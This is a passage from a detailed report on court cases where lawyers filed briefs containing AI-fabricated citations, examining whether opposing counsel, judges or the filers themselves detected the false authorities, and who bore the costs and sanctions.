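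In both of those cases, a database search could expose the fabricated decisions. In the Oregon Court of Appeals' *Williams v. Honl* (2026), the false quotations and holdings were attributed to real decisions, so the opponent had to read each opinion. In her answering brief, she disputed what the appellant had said about three cases. The opening brief had quoted one of them, *Staten v. Steel*, on private employment disputes. She replied that "Staten does not say this" and that the case did not involve a workplace.

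An objection like that can look to a judge like an ordinary dispute over what a case means, since lawyers overstated holdings long before chatbots existed. The appellant's lawyer then asked to file a new opening brief that would correct the citations "in light of Respondent's answering brief". She did not mention AI. The unusual request led the court to examine the cases itself, and it found problems that the answering brief had not raised, such as a quotation attributed to *Tubra v. Cooke* that does not appear in that case. The court's chart of problem citations lists seven authorities, only three of which the opponent had challenged. The court struck the brief in January 2026 and later concluded that, for six of the nine cases cited, the brief contained invented quotations or propositions that nobody could plausibly draw from them.

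An objection on the docket also does not prove that opposing counsel noticed the fabrication first. In *Lifetime Well v. IBSpot.com*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania was already drafting an order to show cause about IBSpot.com's motion when it decided to wait to see whether Lifetime Well's lawyers would also use false citations. Their brief, filed on November 18, 2025, contained none and flagged one quotation that did not exist. A researcher who read only the parties' filings would credit Lifetime Well's lawyers with discovering the problem.

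### Who pays for the search

In American courts each side normally pays its own lawyers, so the opposing client pays for the time spent tracking down an invented case. Judges have begun to shift that cost to the filer. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* counts more than $225,000 in attorney fees awarded in four federal cases in the first quarter of 2026.

The largest award in the table below comes from *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery. *Parade of Horribles* (NWSidebar, 2026) reports that the court dismissed the plaintiffs' claims, fined their lead lawyer $15,500 and awarded the defendants their fees. *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (Mealey's, 2026) adds that local counsel had to pay 15 percent of the fee award because he took no meaningful part in the case, which allowed the lead lawyer to file a brief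 with more than 20 fake citations and quotations.

| Case | Payment to the other side | What it covered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* | $94,704.38 | Costs and fees for the summary judgment and sanctions briefing | Mealey's; NWSidebar |
| Chicago Housing Authority case, Illinois state court | $49,500 | Attorney fees, after a post-trial motion with 14 misrepresented legal propositions | UIC Law Library |
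| *Williams v. Honl* | $8,044.25 | About 23 hours spent on the answering brief and the show-cause order | Oregon Court of Appeals |
| *Cassata v. Michael Macrina Architect*, New York state court | $8,000 | Attorney fees and expenses | NYSBA |
| *Montes v. Suns Legacy Partners* | Reasonable fees | Finding the false citations and briefing the sanctions motion | *Montes v. Suns Legacy Partners* |

Only some of these awards pay for detection. In *Honl*, about 3.5 of the 23 hours went to the show-cause order and the request to replace the brief. Most of the rest went into an answering brief that became useless when the court struck the brief it answered. The opponent did say the false material had added to her bill, because she had searched for quotations that were not there and reread cases to make sure she had understood them. The *Montes* order expressly covers the work of discovering the false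 citations. Barago reports that the award in *Support Community* covered only work on the citation errors after the plaintiff had filed its opposition. Checking done while writing the opposition apparently went unpaid.

A lawyer who catches a fabrication can also fail to win sanctions. Mealey's *Sanctions Imposed For Canceled Deposition But Not For Fake Case Citation* (2026) describes a California employment case in which the employer sought sanctions over what it said was an invented case. The magistrate judge refused because the plaintiff's lawyer had promptly corrected the brief. In *Montes*, the court remarked that the plaintiff's lawyers could have avoided sanctions altogether by being more forthcoming. The opponent is therefore most likely to recover its costs when the filer reacts badly to the warning. If the filer apologizes and fixes the brief, both sides avoid a dispute, but the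 opponent's client may have to pay for the work of finding the problem.

### Fabrications the other side missed

*Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, another federal case in New York, allows a rare comparison between lawyers in the same lawsuit. Volokh (2026), in *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate*, reports that the plaintiff's lawyer answered two sets of defendants' motions to dismiss with two briefs that cited numerous nonexistent cases. Two defendants pointed out the false citations in a joint reply, and the court issued an order to show cause. Barago recounts that a third defendant's lawyers filed a brief supporting sanctions and asking for fees only after that order. The court refused the fee request in April 2026. The third defendant's reply had not mentioned the invented cases, and its lawyers had not shown how many hours they had spent on them.

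The respondents in *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California employment appeal, missed much more. Karabin (2025) reports in *Ruling adds a potential new layer to cases involving AI-generated fake citations* that 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated, and that the reply brief contained many more. The Court of Appeal discovered them and ordered the appellant's lawyer to pay it $10,000. It refused to award the respondents their fees, partly because they "did not alert the court to the fabricated citations" and seemed to have learned of them from its order to show cause, but also because they had not submitted a declaration of what they had spent.

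*Noland* counts against the idea that answering an argument exposes its false authorities, because the respondents answered the arguments and won the appeal without catching the fabrications. Many of the invented quotations were attributed to real decisions, so a quick search for the case name would not have exposed them. A lawyer with the stronger argument can also win without reading everything the other side cites.

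In other cases, the false material supported a point that neither side disputed. In *Dec v. Mullin*, which the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit decided in March 2026, a noncitizen had been refused a visa waiver. Hoffee and Berman's *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations* quotes the court's account of the opening brief, which cited two nonexistent cases and included an invented quotation in its standard-of-review section. That section states how closely the appeals court should examine the decision below. Lawyers reuse much of its wording from one brief to the next, and Dec's lawyer thought she had probably copied hers from an older brief. An opponent who accepts the standard has no reason to look up the cases cited for it.

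Something similar happened in *Landberg v. City of New York*, a state appeal in which one lawyer had relied on a legal standard that did not exist. In the part of the oral argument reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy, Presiding Justice Hector LaSalle asked a property owner's lawyer why he had not told the court. The lawyer said that he "didn't notice in particular" that the principle was wrong and promised to check every case in future, even those cited for general principles. The city's lawyer said that she had read all the briefs but concentrated on a different issue. Clients usually pay lawyers to look for the points that could hurt them, and both lawyers were reading for those points.

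Opposing counsel in *Nuvola v. Wright*, a Minnesota case, admitted that he had not reviewed the cases his opponent cited. After the hearing, Judge Laurie Miller looked up the key authorities herself and discovered that some of the cases did not exist.

### Must a lawyer check the other side's citations?

Judges have started to criticize lawyers for missing an opponent's fake citations. LawSites' *A New Wrinkle in AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) suggested that *Noland* might be the first decision to touch on whether lawyers have a duty to detect and report them. Two months later, Miller was much more forceful in the Hennepin County District Court's *Nuvola v. Wright* (2025), writing that each side's lawyers must answer the other's arguments and that this duty includes "a basic cite-check" of the opponent's cases.

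The judges want opposing counsel to check citations mainly because a court may otherwise decide a case on law that does not exist. In *Elizondo v. City of Laredo*, a federal judge in Texas warned that errors might "persist undetected" and lead to an outcome without legal support. A federal judge in Mississippi quoted that warning in *Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District* and told all parties to be diligent in flagging AI misuse. Miller wrote that the court became "the last line of defense" because the opponent had not checked the brief. If the opponent had, Miller could have taken the missing cases into account at the hearing.

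Some judges also think the check is now easy. The Seventh Circuit noted in *Dec* that lawyers can submit an entire brief to Westlaw or LexisNexis, and Miller pointed to Westlaw's Quick Check, which accepts an adversary's brief as well as the lawyer's own. April Dawson, a law school dean who tracks these decisions, argues in the ABA Journal that lawyers' duty to represent their clients zealously includes carefully reading the cases an opponent relies on.

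The main objection to such a duty is that the innocent party must do the checking that the filer skipped. A chatbot can produce a page of citations in seconds, but a person needs hours to sort the real ones from the false. A Mississippi federal court called this a "creation-response imbalance" in *Ferris v. Amazon.com Services*, and the Oregon Court of Appeals quoted *Ferris* when it awarded fees in *Honl*. Wilkinson, the ethics committee member, calls it "somewhat of a slippery slope" to sanction lawyers whose own submissions are accurate.

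Fee awards answer only part of this objection. If a firm spends an hour checking each of 100 opposing briefs and finds invented cases in one, a judge may make the filer pay for the hour spent on that brief and for the dispute that follows, but the firm's clients still pay for the other 99 hours. The rarer fabrications are, the more clean briefs the firm has to check to find each false one. Reading the cases that an opponent's main arguments depend on adds little cost, since a careful lawyer would do it anyway. Most of the added cost comes from checking the remaining citations, which is where the false authorities in *Dec* and *Landberg* turned up. Automated tools reduce that cost, but they mainly help detect cases that do not exist.

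So far, opposing counsel's duty to catch fake cases is more an expectation than a rule. Rule 11 applies to the person who presents a paper to the court, and Hoffee and Berman conclude that it would not support sanctions against an opponent who merely failed to uncover a fake case. That changes if the opponent repeats the fake case in a signed response. They also suggest that the Seventh Circuit's comment in *Dec* may be dicta, a remark that the court did not need for its decision and that later courts need not follow. The comment was mild. The court said that the opposing lawyers' failure to catch the errors "gives us pause, albeit to a lesser degree".

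The trial court statements carry even less weight as precedent, because trial judges do not bind one another. Miller wrote of an obligation but found the lawyer's conduct not sanctionable, and the judge in *Elizondo* reached the same conclusion about the city's lawyers. The Volokh Conspiracy doubts that courts will sanction lawyers for missing an opponent's hallucinations, but advises lawyers who have Westlaw to run its checking tool on the other side's filings, if only to avoid annoying the judge.

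A miss can still hurt the client. In *Noland*, it contributed to the loss of a fee award. The ABA Journal describes another example, *Torres Campos v. Munoz*, a California dispute over custody of a dog. Munoz's lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter. Torres's lawyer answered the letter without noticing, and later drafted a proposed order that cited the same cases. The trial court adopted the order. On appeal, Torres argued that the trial court had relied on fake law. The appeals court agreed that this was an error but held that he had forfeited the claim, because his own lawyer had submitted the order and never objected to the citations.

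*Torres Campos* comes closest to enforcing a duty to check an opponent's citations, but the appeals court refused to excuse the forfeiture because the lawyer had breached her duty in her own document, by "submitting the proposed order without verifying the citations". That reasoning doesn't cover a lawyer who overlooks a fake case but never repeats it. In these decisions, the only consequences for such lawyers have been a lost claim for fees and criticism from the court.

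## When do judges and their clerks find it first?

When opposing counsel misses a fabricated citation, the judge or the law clerks who research and draft for the judge usually find it while preparing a ruling. They look up a case that the ruling may depend on and either cannot find it or discover that it does not contain the quoted words. This tends to happen weeks after the filing, and the first search often covers only some of the citations.

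### Why courts come to it late

A judge usually starts work on a motion only after the other side has responded, the filer has had a chance to reply, and the motion has waited in a queue. A law clerk then typically reads the briefs together, looks up the main authorities and drafts a ruling or a memo for the judge. By then, opposing counsel has had a chance to object.

In *Nuvola v. Wright*, the Minnesota court discovered the fabrications after it had held its hearing. A lawyer named in the opinion as Mr. Knaak had relied on nonexistent cases to argue that the dispute belonged in arbitration. In the excerpt The Volokh Conspiracy reprints, Judge Laurie Miller describes an "old-fashioned process" of looking up the key cases and reading them to decide whether she agreed with the lawyers' interpretation. She was not looking for fabrications and did not use Westlaw's checking tool. She referred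 Knaak to the state's lawyer discipline office.

*Elizondo v. City of Laredo*, an employment case, shows the usual timing. According to the *Order* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, Karina Elizondo's lawyer responded on May 22, 2025, to the city's May 16 motion to dismiss. Judge Marina Garcia Marmolejo found the false citations when she reviewed the response, and she issued an order to show cause on June 19, 28 days after the filing. The response cited four cases with details so wrong that they mixed up state and federal courts, and it misrepresented what the cases held. Its only accurate citation was to a case the city had already cited.

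Social Security appeals follow a similar sequence. In *Mavy v. Commissioner of Social Security*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona, the plaintiff's lawyer filed her opening brief on May 27, 2025, and the government answered on June 12. The court then found, in its own review, that most of the cases cited in the opening brief did not exist, did not support the point, or were misquoted or miscited. It issued an order to show cause between the government's brief and the lawyer's response on July 31, so it found the errors between 16 and 65 days after the opening brief was filed.

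Appeals courts may not look closely until they prepare for argument. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* reports that the New York panel in *Landberg v. City of New York* was preparing for argument when it noticed at least three apparently fictitious cases in the plaintiff's brief. Ten other citations misrepresented the law. Presiding Justice LaSalle and Justice Valerie Brathwaite Nelson both criticized the opposing lawyers for not raising the problem. Brathwaite Nelson thought any appellate lawyer who did the work would have noticed something wrong in the brief's wording.

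In a California appeal, neither side requested oral argument in time, so the case was submitted for decision on October 3, 2025. Thirteen days later, the California Court of Appeal (2025) issued an order to show cause over four citations whose volume and page numbers led to cases with different names. Cases with the names the lawyer gave existed, but they did not support his points either.

The date of a sanction is a poor indication of when the court noticed the fabricated citations. The Delaware federal court that discovered AI-generated authorities in a brief did not impose sanctions until the following year, according to Law360. That gap includes both the time before the court discovered them and the sanctions proceedings.

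### An afternoon in *Lacey v. State Farm*

A court can find fabricated citations much faster when someone is waiting for the brief. In *Lacey*, an insurance case, a retired magistrate judge named Michael Wilner had to decide, as special master, which internal documents State Farm could withhold as privileged. After a hearing on April 7, 2025, he asked both sides for supplemental briefs. The plaintiff's brief reached him at about noon on April 14 (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2025).

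Wilner later wrote that he "was persuaded (or at least intrigued)" by the brief's authorities, so he went to Westlaw to read them. The brief included a long quotation from *National Steel Products v. Superior Court* that strongly supported the plaintiff's position, but the opinion did not contain those words. The brief also quoted *Booth v. Allstate*, which seemed just as helpful. Wilner entered the citation, then searched for any California or Ninth Circuit case with both names in its title, and found nothing. At about 4 p.m. he emailed the lawyers that he couldn't find the *National Steel* quotation or the *Booth* case as they had presented them.

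Two hours later the lawyers sent a new version without the two items, which an associate said had been "inadvertently included". About half a dozen other AI errors remained. The next day Wilner ordered one of the plaintiff's senior lawyers to personally review every citation and quotation in the original brief. The lawyers' declarations and Wilner's own later review showed that about nine of its 27 citations were wrong in some way, and that at least two of the cases did not exist.

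### What makes a citation look wrong

Wilner had a missing quotation and a case that no search could find, but in other filings the details of a citation contradict each other. Above the Law describes how Chief Judge Holly Brady searched for a case that a complaint cited on standing, a party's right to bring a lawsuit. The case number belonged to an unrelated debt case, and the Westlaw number returned nothing. A real case had the same name and a different number, but its docket contained no order from the cited date. The court had raised standing itself in an earlier version of the lawsuit, so Brady had good reason to read that part closely.

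Courts can also consult their own records. Judge Amit Mehta in Washington searched both Westlaw and the court's electronic docketing system for *Moms Against Poverty v. Department of State*, a case cited in a foreign student's lawsuit, and could not find it, according to The Washington Times (2025). A docket lists cases whether or not a publisher has collected their decisions, so it is a stronger test than Westlaw of whether a ruling supposedly made in the same court exists.

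Lawyers cite invented rulings to the courts that supposedly made them. In *Monster Energy v. Pacific Smoke*, a Canadian trademark case in Charlotin's database, the applicant cited a nonexistent 2012 decision numbered as one of the trademark tribunal's own, and the tribunal identified it as an AI hallucination. *Justices ask lawyer about ‘significant errors’ in AI filing* (Dickerson, October 2026) reported that West Virginia's Supreme Court justices had confronted a lawyer about "fabricated" syllabus points, the numbered statements of law at the head of that court's opinions. In *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, decided in June 2026, the Seventh Circuit found that about half of the cases in a brief either did not exist or were falsely labeled as Seventh Circuit decisions. According to UIC Law Library, the panel asked the government's lawyer whether the government should have noticed.

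A judge's memory may not have raised the first doubt in any of these cases, although a judge who does not recognize a ruling under their own name has an immediate reason to doubt it. In *Mavy*, the invented opinions carried the names of three federal judges in Arizona, and Cronkite News (2025) reports that the lawyer had to write to each of them. But the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona explained why it suspected AI by citing an earlier decision, which described hallucinated cases as combining realistic but invented names with actual courts and dates.

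### How much of a brief the court checks

A judge who is reading to reach a decision concentrates on the cases that could settle it. Fabrications among those cases may attract attention because they suit the argument so well. NYSBA notes that invented authorities often favor the person who asked the question. The two items Wilner looked for had seemed to support the plaintiff strongly, and he missed the errors in less important citations until he ordered a full review.

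A court is also more likely to catch a brief with many false citations than one with a single false citation. Suppose a clerk opens five of a brief's 27 citations at random and reads each one closely enough to spot an error. If nine of the 27 are false, as in *Lacey*, the clerk has an 89 percent chance of opening at least one false citation. If only one is false, the chance is 19 percent. Clerks don't choose at random, so the actual chances may differ.

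Finding one fabricated citation can lead a court to check many others. In the defamation case *Coomer v. Lindell*, Judge Nina Wang identified nearly thirty defective citations in a single brief, according to The National Law Review. Courts do not usually check so thoroughly from the start, partly because they expect lawyers to have checked their own citations. LaSalle told the lawyers in *Landberg* that their profession depends on "an element of trust".

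### Both sides in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*

That trust failed in *Withers*, a Mississippi case in which both sides cited invented decisions and neither caught the other's. Tom Withers, a Louisiana lawyer, was suing the city of Aberdeen over legal fees. Each side had an out-of-state lead lawyer and a Mississippi lawyer as local counsel: Kathleen Wilson and Shauncey Hunter Ridgeway for Withers, and Kathryn Williams and Mark McClinton for the city.

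The *Sanctions Order* issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi on June 8, 2026, describes what both sides filed. On November 5, 2025, the city moved for summary judgment with a brief that cited one invented case, *Miller v. City of Greenville*. Withers's response cited two more, *City of Grenada v. Harrelson* and *Crittendon v. State Farm*. The city then cited another three, *Riley v. City of Tupelo*, *Buckner v. Walker* and *Harris v. City of Grenada*, in a brief contesting the size of a fee award that its lawyers had to pay in place of the city.

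Judge Sharion Aycock could not find the six authorities while reviewing the two motions. On December 10, 35 days after the city's first brief, she issued an *Order to Show Cause* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, 2025) on her own initiative. She told the lawyers to bring two copies of each case to a hearing and be ready to discuss any authority in any of their filings. All four lawyers first learned from this order that their own briefs cited invented cases.

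The city's second brief attributed all three of its invented cases to Aycock's district court. The case number for *Buckner* included the letters "SA", which match her initials and also appear in the number of *Withers*. Williams had apparently cited to Aycock a ruling that Aycock never made. The orders do not mention this, so it may have had nothing to do with how the fabrications were discovered.

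The two sides' failures probably had the same cause. Williams used an AI tool for research, Wilson used one to draft, and neither verified the cases it supplied. A lawyer who does not look up her own authorities is unlikely to look up her opponent's. The local lawyers were no real check, because neither reviewed the citations in filings that carried their signatures. McClinton did not know that the city's motions were being filed, although he received the automatic notice afterward. Nothing in the orders suggests that anyone in *Withers* had noticed the other side's invented cases, though a lawyer who did might keep quiet if her own brief also contained some.

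The court found the problem while working on two motions, and Aycock's search missed errors outside the briefs the court listed. After the show-cause order, Ridgeway checked every citation in Withers's filings since the case had moved to the Mississippi court. She disclosed misrepresentations of law in several other filings, including a fake quotation, and found one of the invented cases in a separate filing as well.

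Wilson said she had not known AI could invent cases, and Aycock did not believe her. Williams's firm's policy required lawyers to verify the software's output. Williams also tried to avoid attending the hearing in person by citing a conflicting court conference in New Jersey. Aycock checked that too and found that the other court had postponed the conference two days before she scheduled her hearing.

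Aycock revoked both out-of-state lawyers' permission to appear in the case and barred them from her district court for two years. She fined Williams $3,500 and Wilson $2,500. She disqualified the two local lawyers, fined them $1,000 each, and referred all four lawyers for discipline. Wilson expected the bar associations to review her conduct and called that fair, according to Mississippi Free Press' *AI Hallucinations Prompt Mississippi Judge to Boot All Lawyers From Case* (2026). By then, a Louisiana bankruptcy court had sanctioned Wilson for two filings that cited nonexistent cases and statutes. She had submitted those filings about two months after apologizing at Aycock's hearing.

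### When nobody else is likely to check

In *Withers*, each side had a chance to check the other's brief, but sometimes a filing reaches the judge before any opponent has to answer it. In *Lacey*, both sides submitted their briefs to Wilner at the same time, so neither had responded to the other. The plaintiff's lawyers later argued that, because of this timing, their errors had not harmed State Farm. Wilner gave the argument no weight, but the timing does mean that State Farm's lawyers had not overlooked the false citations when he found them.

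Unopposed motions create a similar gap. When a class action settles, the plaintiffs ask the judge to approve the deal, and the defendant, who also wants approval, has little reason to challenge the motion's citations. The absent class members usually have no separate lawyer checking the brief. Duane Morris' *AI Hallucinated Case Citations Prompt Sanctions And Delay Class Action Settlement* (2026), a law firm's account, describes a case in which the plaintiff's lawyer used AI-generated citations in motions for preliminary approval. Magistrate Judge Cousins struck the motions, did not allow the lawyer to refile them and found him inadequate to represent the class. The judge also imposed a $250 sanction and referred the lawyer to the court's conduct committee.

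An opponent without a lawyer may not know how to check a case or that it needs checking. Willison (2025) quotes Joe Patrice of Above the Law, who had expected that such a litigant would eventually miss a fake case and a busy judge would then sign the other side's proposed order. Patrice was writing after a trial court had based an order on invented cases.

An opposing lawyer has a lesser version of the same problem if they lack a full legal database, as the firm behind the filing in *Mata* did. Failing to find a case on CourtListener alone would leave such a lawyer unsure whether it exists.

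When an opponent had no brief to answer or no practical way to check the citations, the court's discovery is not evidence of how well opposing lawyers read. To count who notices first, researchers would need to separate those cases from ones like *Elizondo*, where the city had lawyers and a chance to reply.

### What the work costs courts

Most judges only describe the burden, but Wilner could give a dollar figure because special masters charge fees. The work on the false citations in *Lacey* cost about $26,100, including service charges, for reviewing the versions of the brief, writing orders, reading the responses and holding a hearing. He had found the first two problems in a single afternoon, so most of the expense probably came from dealing with the fabrications after that. State Farm had advanced his fees, and he ordered the plaintiff's two law firms to repay them. He also ordered the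 firms to pay $5,000 toward State Farm's own legal costs, which were nearly $25,000 for its brief and the hearing.

Judges also complain about the work that follows a discovery. Magistrate Judge Lee Dunst, of the federal court for the Eastern District of New York, found that five cases cited in a plaintiff's motion did not exist. In his April 2025 sanctions order in *Benjamin v. Costco Wholesale*, quoted by Bloomberg Government, he wrote that he had "no choice but to survey the case law regarding attorney misconduct" involving AI when he should have been "resolving a routine matter of civil procedure". Three months later, Garcia Marmolejo cited his order in *Elizondo*. She wrote that her Laredo division has one of the busiest dockets in the country and "scant resources to spare" for finding false citations, let alone studying the growing law on how to punish them.

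Federal courts set Rule 11 sanctions at what is needed to deter others, not to match the harm done. Garcia Marmolejo settled on $2,500 and three hours of legal education. The four fines in *Withers* came to $8,000 and went to the court's registry, so they did not compensate the parties. Aycock could not decide the summary judgment motion on the tainted briefs, so she stayed the case and canceled a trial set for March 23, 2026. Her sanctions order came 180 days after the order to show cause. It left both sides without lawyers and gave them until August 7 to find new ones, though Withers could choose to represent himself.

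## Do the filing lawyers ever find the fabrication themselves after filing?

Filing lawyers sometimes find an invented citation before anyone else does, but few examples are known, and in most of them the lawyer hid or was vague about what had happened. Accounts of lawyers who "caught" or "reported" their own errors tend to mix up finding the error unprompted, confirming it after a warning, and telling the court. Sullivan & Cromwell, for example, reported its own errors to a bankruptcy court only after Boies Schiller had pointed them out.

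Filing lawyers much more often confirm a fabrication after someone else has pointed it out. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a New Jersey lawyer named Rajan, who filed an AI-written brief in federal court on February 20, 2026. He tried to look up the cases only after opposing counsel told the court about six false citations. He found that one case did not exist and the other five citations had errors. "So that's when I knew there's a problem," he said. Judge Kai Scott fined him $5,000. She had also fined him $2,500 about a year earlier for relying on AI in two other motions.

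Fucile surveyed the early cases in *Fessing Up*, a legal ethics column for Washington State's bar, and wrote that opposing counsel or the court discovered the error "in almost all instances", though he gave no count.

### Found before any recorded warning

A search of court orders, press accounts and legal blogs turned up five matters in which a lawyer on the filing side noticed the problem before any recorded warning. No lawyer in those matters found an invented case in their own filing and promptly told the court that it was invented.

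In the Michael Cohen matter, a lawyer other than the one who filed the brief discovered the fabricated citations. The filing lawyer apologized and said he would have withdrawn them immediately if given the chance. According to Fucile, the judge believed him and imposed no sanctions.

Colorado lawyer Zachariah Crabill discovered the fake ChatGPT cases in his motion, which he called "garbage", within four days of filing it. The disciplinary opinion posted by Law360 dates the motion to May 2023, and the hearing was on May 5. The Denver Gazette's *Disciplinary judge approves lawyer's suspension for using ChatGPT to generate fake cases* reports that he texted his paralegal on the morning of the hearing and started looking for real cases to show the judge. At the hearing, he said nothing about the fake cases until Judge Eric Bentley raised the citations, and then he blamed a legal intern. Six days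 later he admitted in an affidavit that he had used ChatGPT, and he afterward explained that he had "panicked". He agreed to a suspension, of which he had to serve 90 days.

The fullest account of a lawyer finding the fabrication first is in the Ninth Circuit's *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), an asylum case. Mike Sethi's opening brief cited two nonexistent cases, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder". The government's lawyers did not flag them, and both sides asked the court to decide the case without oral argument. The judges refused, so Sethi's colleague William Rounds had to prepare to argue the case, and he found both fakes while doing so.

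Sethi then filed a motion to correct the brief. It called the two citations "typographical errors" and offered real cases with similar names, *Udo v. Garland* and *Lai v. Holder*, but did not mention AI. At the argument in October 2025, Rounds told the judges three times that nobody had used AI, then conceded under further questioning that the person who drafted the brief might have. The court inferred that the two lawyers had picked the real cases with the closest-sounding names to hide where the fake ones came from. It fined each lawyer $2,500 and suspended both from practicing before it for six months. The judges wrote that they might have imposed lesser sanctions if the motion had disclosed the AI use and apologized for the failure to check.

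In *Laguna HW v. Wilson*, described in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Another Example of a Lawyer-Filed Brief*, the appellants' lawyer moved to strike parts of the opening brief at least six weeks before the respondent's brief was due. The lawyer said a "recent review" had found pieces of a working document that were never meant for the court. The amended brief dropped many of the cited cases. The lawyer did not mention AI in the motion, but the respondent later suggested in its brief that AI had probably invented those cases.

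Courts have reason to test that explanation, though it may be true. Brinsa's November 2026 blog post *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a federal prosecutor who blamed fabricated quotations on a draft filed by mistake. The Justice Department's misconduct office found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candor by not disclosing that the quotations came from his use of an AI platform.

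Only one of the five lawyers both found errors in his own filing and was open about them, and he had not cited any invented cases. He represented the plaintiff in a patent dispute, *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc*, and had used an AI tool to draft a reply brief. Parts of the brief argued for the wrong definitions of the patent's terms. He told opposing counsel when he discovered this, and the two sides wrote to the court together. Judge Jennifer Choe-Groves ordered him to explain himself, held a hearing in August 2026 and declined to sanction him, noting that he had disclosed the errors quickly and had not been evasive. The defendants had already spent time answering the mistaken arguments.

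Crabill and Rounds both went back to the citations because they were about to face a judge. A lawyer whose motion is decided without a hearing has no such reason to recheck citations, so someone else is more likely to find the fabrication.

### Why early corrections leave so little trace

When a lawyer corrects a brief early and completely, the judge usually has nothing to rule on, so the correction rarely enters the collections. Rule 11 disputes in general often end without a ruling too. IP/DE (2025), a blog about intellectual property cases in Delaware, reports that lawyers there often threaten sanctions motions but rulings are uncommon. *Laguna* became known because a blogger compared the lists of cases in the two versions of the brief. *Disruptive Resources* produced an opinion because Choe-Groves asked for an explanation even after the lawyer had come forward.

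Lawyers who find an invented case and say nothing are just as hard to detect, because they usually leave no evidence unless somebody else finds the case too. The record therefore misses both the most honest and the least honest of the lawyers who recheck their filings. It mostly contains those whose cover stories failed, so self-detection may be more common and more honest than it appears.

Lawyers' own accounts can also overstate how often they find these errors themselves. When lawyers say they found an error unprompted, the court often has only their word for it, and the other side may have privately emailed them about it first.

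### Denial after a warning

Lawyers do not always admit a fabrication after being warned about it. *In re Jackson Hospital & Clinic, Inc* (U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Middle District of Alabama, 2025) describes a motion by Cassie Preston of the law firm Gordon Rees, who represented a creditor seeking payment from the bankrupt hospital's Medicare money. On July 29, 2025, Preston asked the court to reconsider two rulings against her client. On August 21, the hospital and one of its lenders each filed a list of invented cases, false quotations and misdescribed holdings in her motion, and both suspected AI. The judge had independently checked the motion's citations because her earlier filings had made him skeptical.

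Less than 90 minutes before the hearing on August 26, Preston filed two more documents. One dismissed the "speculation of 'AI use'" as unsupported, and the new filings repeated a fabricated quotation from the first motion. At the hearing, the judge reminded her of the rule against false statements to a court and asked whether anyone had used generative AI to prepare the motion. "No, sir," she answered, adding that a younger attorney had started it. He offered a recess and encouraged her to call her firm's leaders. She did not call them, according to the firm's response to the court (Gordon Rees, 2025), and management learned of the problem only after the judge issued an order to show cause on August 28.

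Fifty-eight days after the hearing, on October 23, Preston admitted that she had misled the court. Someone other than a firm associate had used AI, and she had known about it. The judge reprimanded her and revoked her permission to appear in the case. Gordon Rees had meanwhile paid the two opponents the full $55,721.20 in fees they asked for, and the judge imposed no further sanction on the firm as long as it carried out more training.

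A warning in one case can lead a firm to search its other filings. Gordon Rees pulled about 2,700 documents that Preston had prepared, and a partner cite-checked the court filings among them. The partner found one more hallucination, in a Georgia case, but someone had already alerted that court. After Butler Snow lawyers cited cases invented by ChatGPT in an Alabama federal lawsuit, the firm reviewed two years of their filings and found no others, according to Gordon Rees. ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers* reports that Butler Snow also hired an outside firm, which assigned 28 lawyers to check more than 2,400 citations. In *Withers*, by contrast, Shauncey Hunter Ridgeway reviewed her side's older filings and found errors that nobody had raised.

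### Corrections that keep the false law

Lawyers who admit an error quickly may still not fix it. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery, Richard Rollo filed a brief on January 22, 2026, and his opponents flagged fictitious citations and fabricated quotations in it five days later. Few lawyers have responded faster than Rollo did. The next day he told the court that he had used a generative AI tool without verifying the citations, and he filed a corrected brief.

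In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) found that in correcting the brief, Rollo had "merely deleted quotation marks while preserving the fabricated legal synthesis". The corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil*, a case about using company money for personal benefit, for the idea that people in positions of trust usually have financial interests aligned with their companies. When the opponents pointed out the remaining errors, Rollo complained that they should have talked to him before going to the court. Will answered that there is "nothing to negotiate" about false citations. Her order of July 1 required Rollo and his firm to explain themselves. Brinsa reports that Rollo chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and that Will eventually ordered him to pay $2,500 but spared the firm because of its AI policy and training.

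*Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, the Oregon winery dispute, followed a similar course more slowly. Vaquill AI's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026) reconstructs the dates from the court's orders. The defendants identified two nonexistent cases on April 4, 2025. Three weeks later the plaintiffs filed a notice of errata that did not acknowledge or amend the passages relying on them, and on May 2 they filed a reply brief with six more. The plaintiffs filed amended briefs on May 26, 52 days after the first warning. These removed the invented cases and quotations but kept the statements of law without any citation. The judge called this an attempted "coverup" and dismissed the plaintiffs' claims.

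In both cases the lawyers treated only the citation as wrong, though the sentence it supported was also false or unsupported. Replacing the case fixes that only if the new case supports the sentence. In *Lnu*, Sethi replaced "Eduardo" with *Udo*, which did not support his claim about reports on conditions in a country. He also missed a second citation to "Lay" and two false quotations elsewhere in the brief. A request to change the brief's wording along with a citation may be one sign of this kind of repair. Sethi had asked to change "affidavits" to "corroboration", apparently because the replacement case did not mention affidavits. The lawyer in *Tercero v. Sacramento Logistics* (2025) likewise called her mistakes typographical and supplied replacements, though they affected 14 of the 24 cases she had cited.

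Fully correcting a fabricated citation can hurt the client, because the lawyers must either find real authority for the point or drop it, and a court may not allow new authority at that stage. The *Laguna* lawyers cut the suspect citations without replacing them, which The Volokh Conspiracy called a considerable harm from the original error.

### Does leniency give lawyers a reason to look again?

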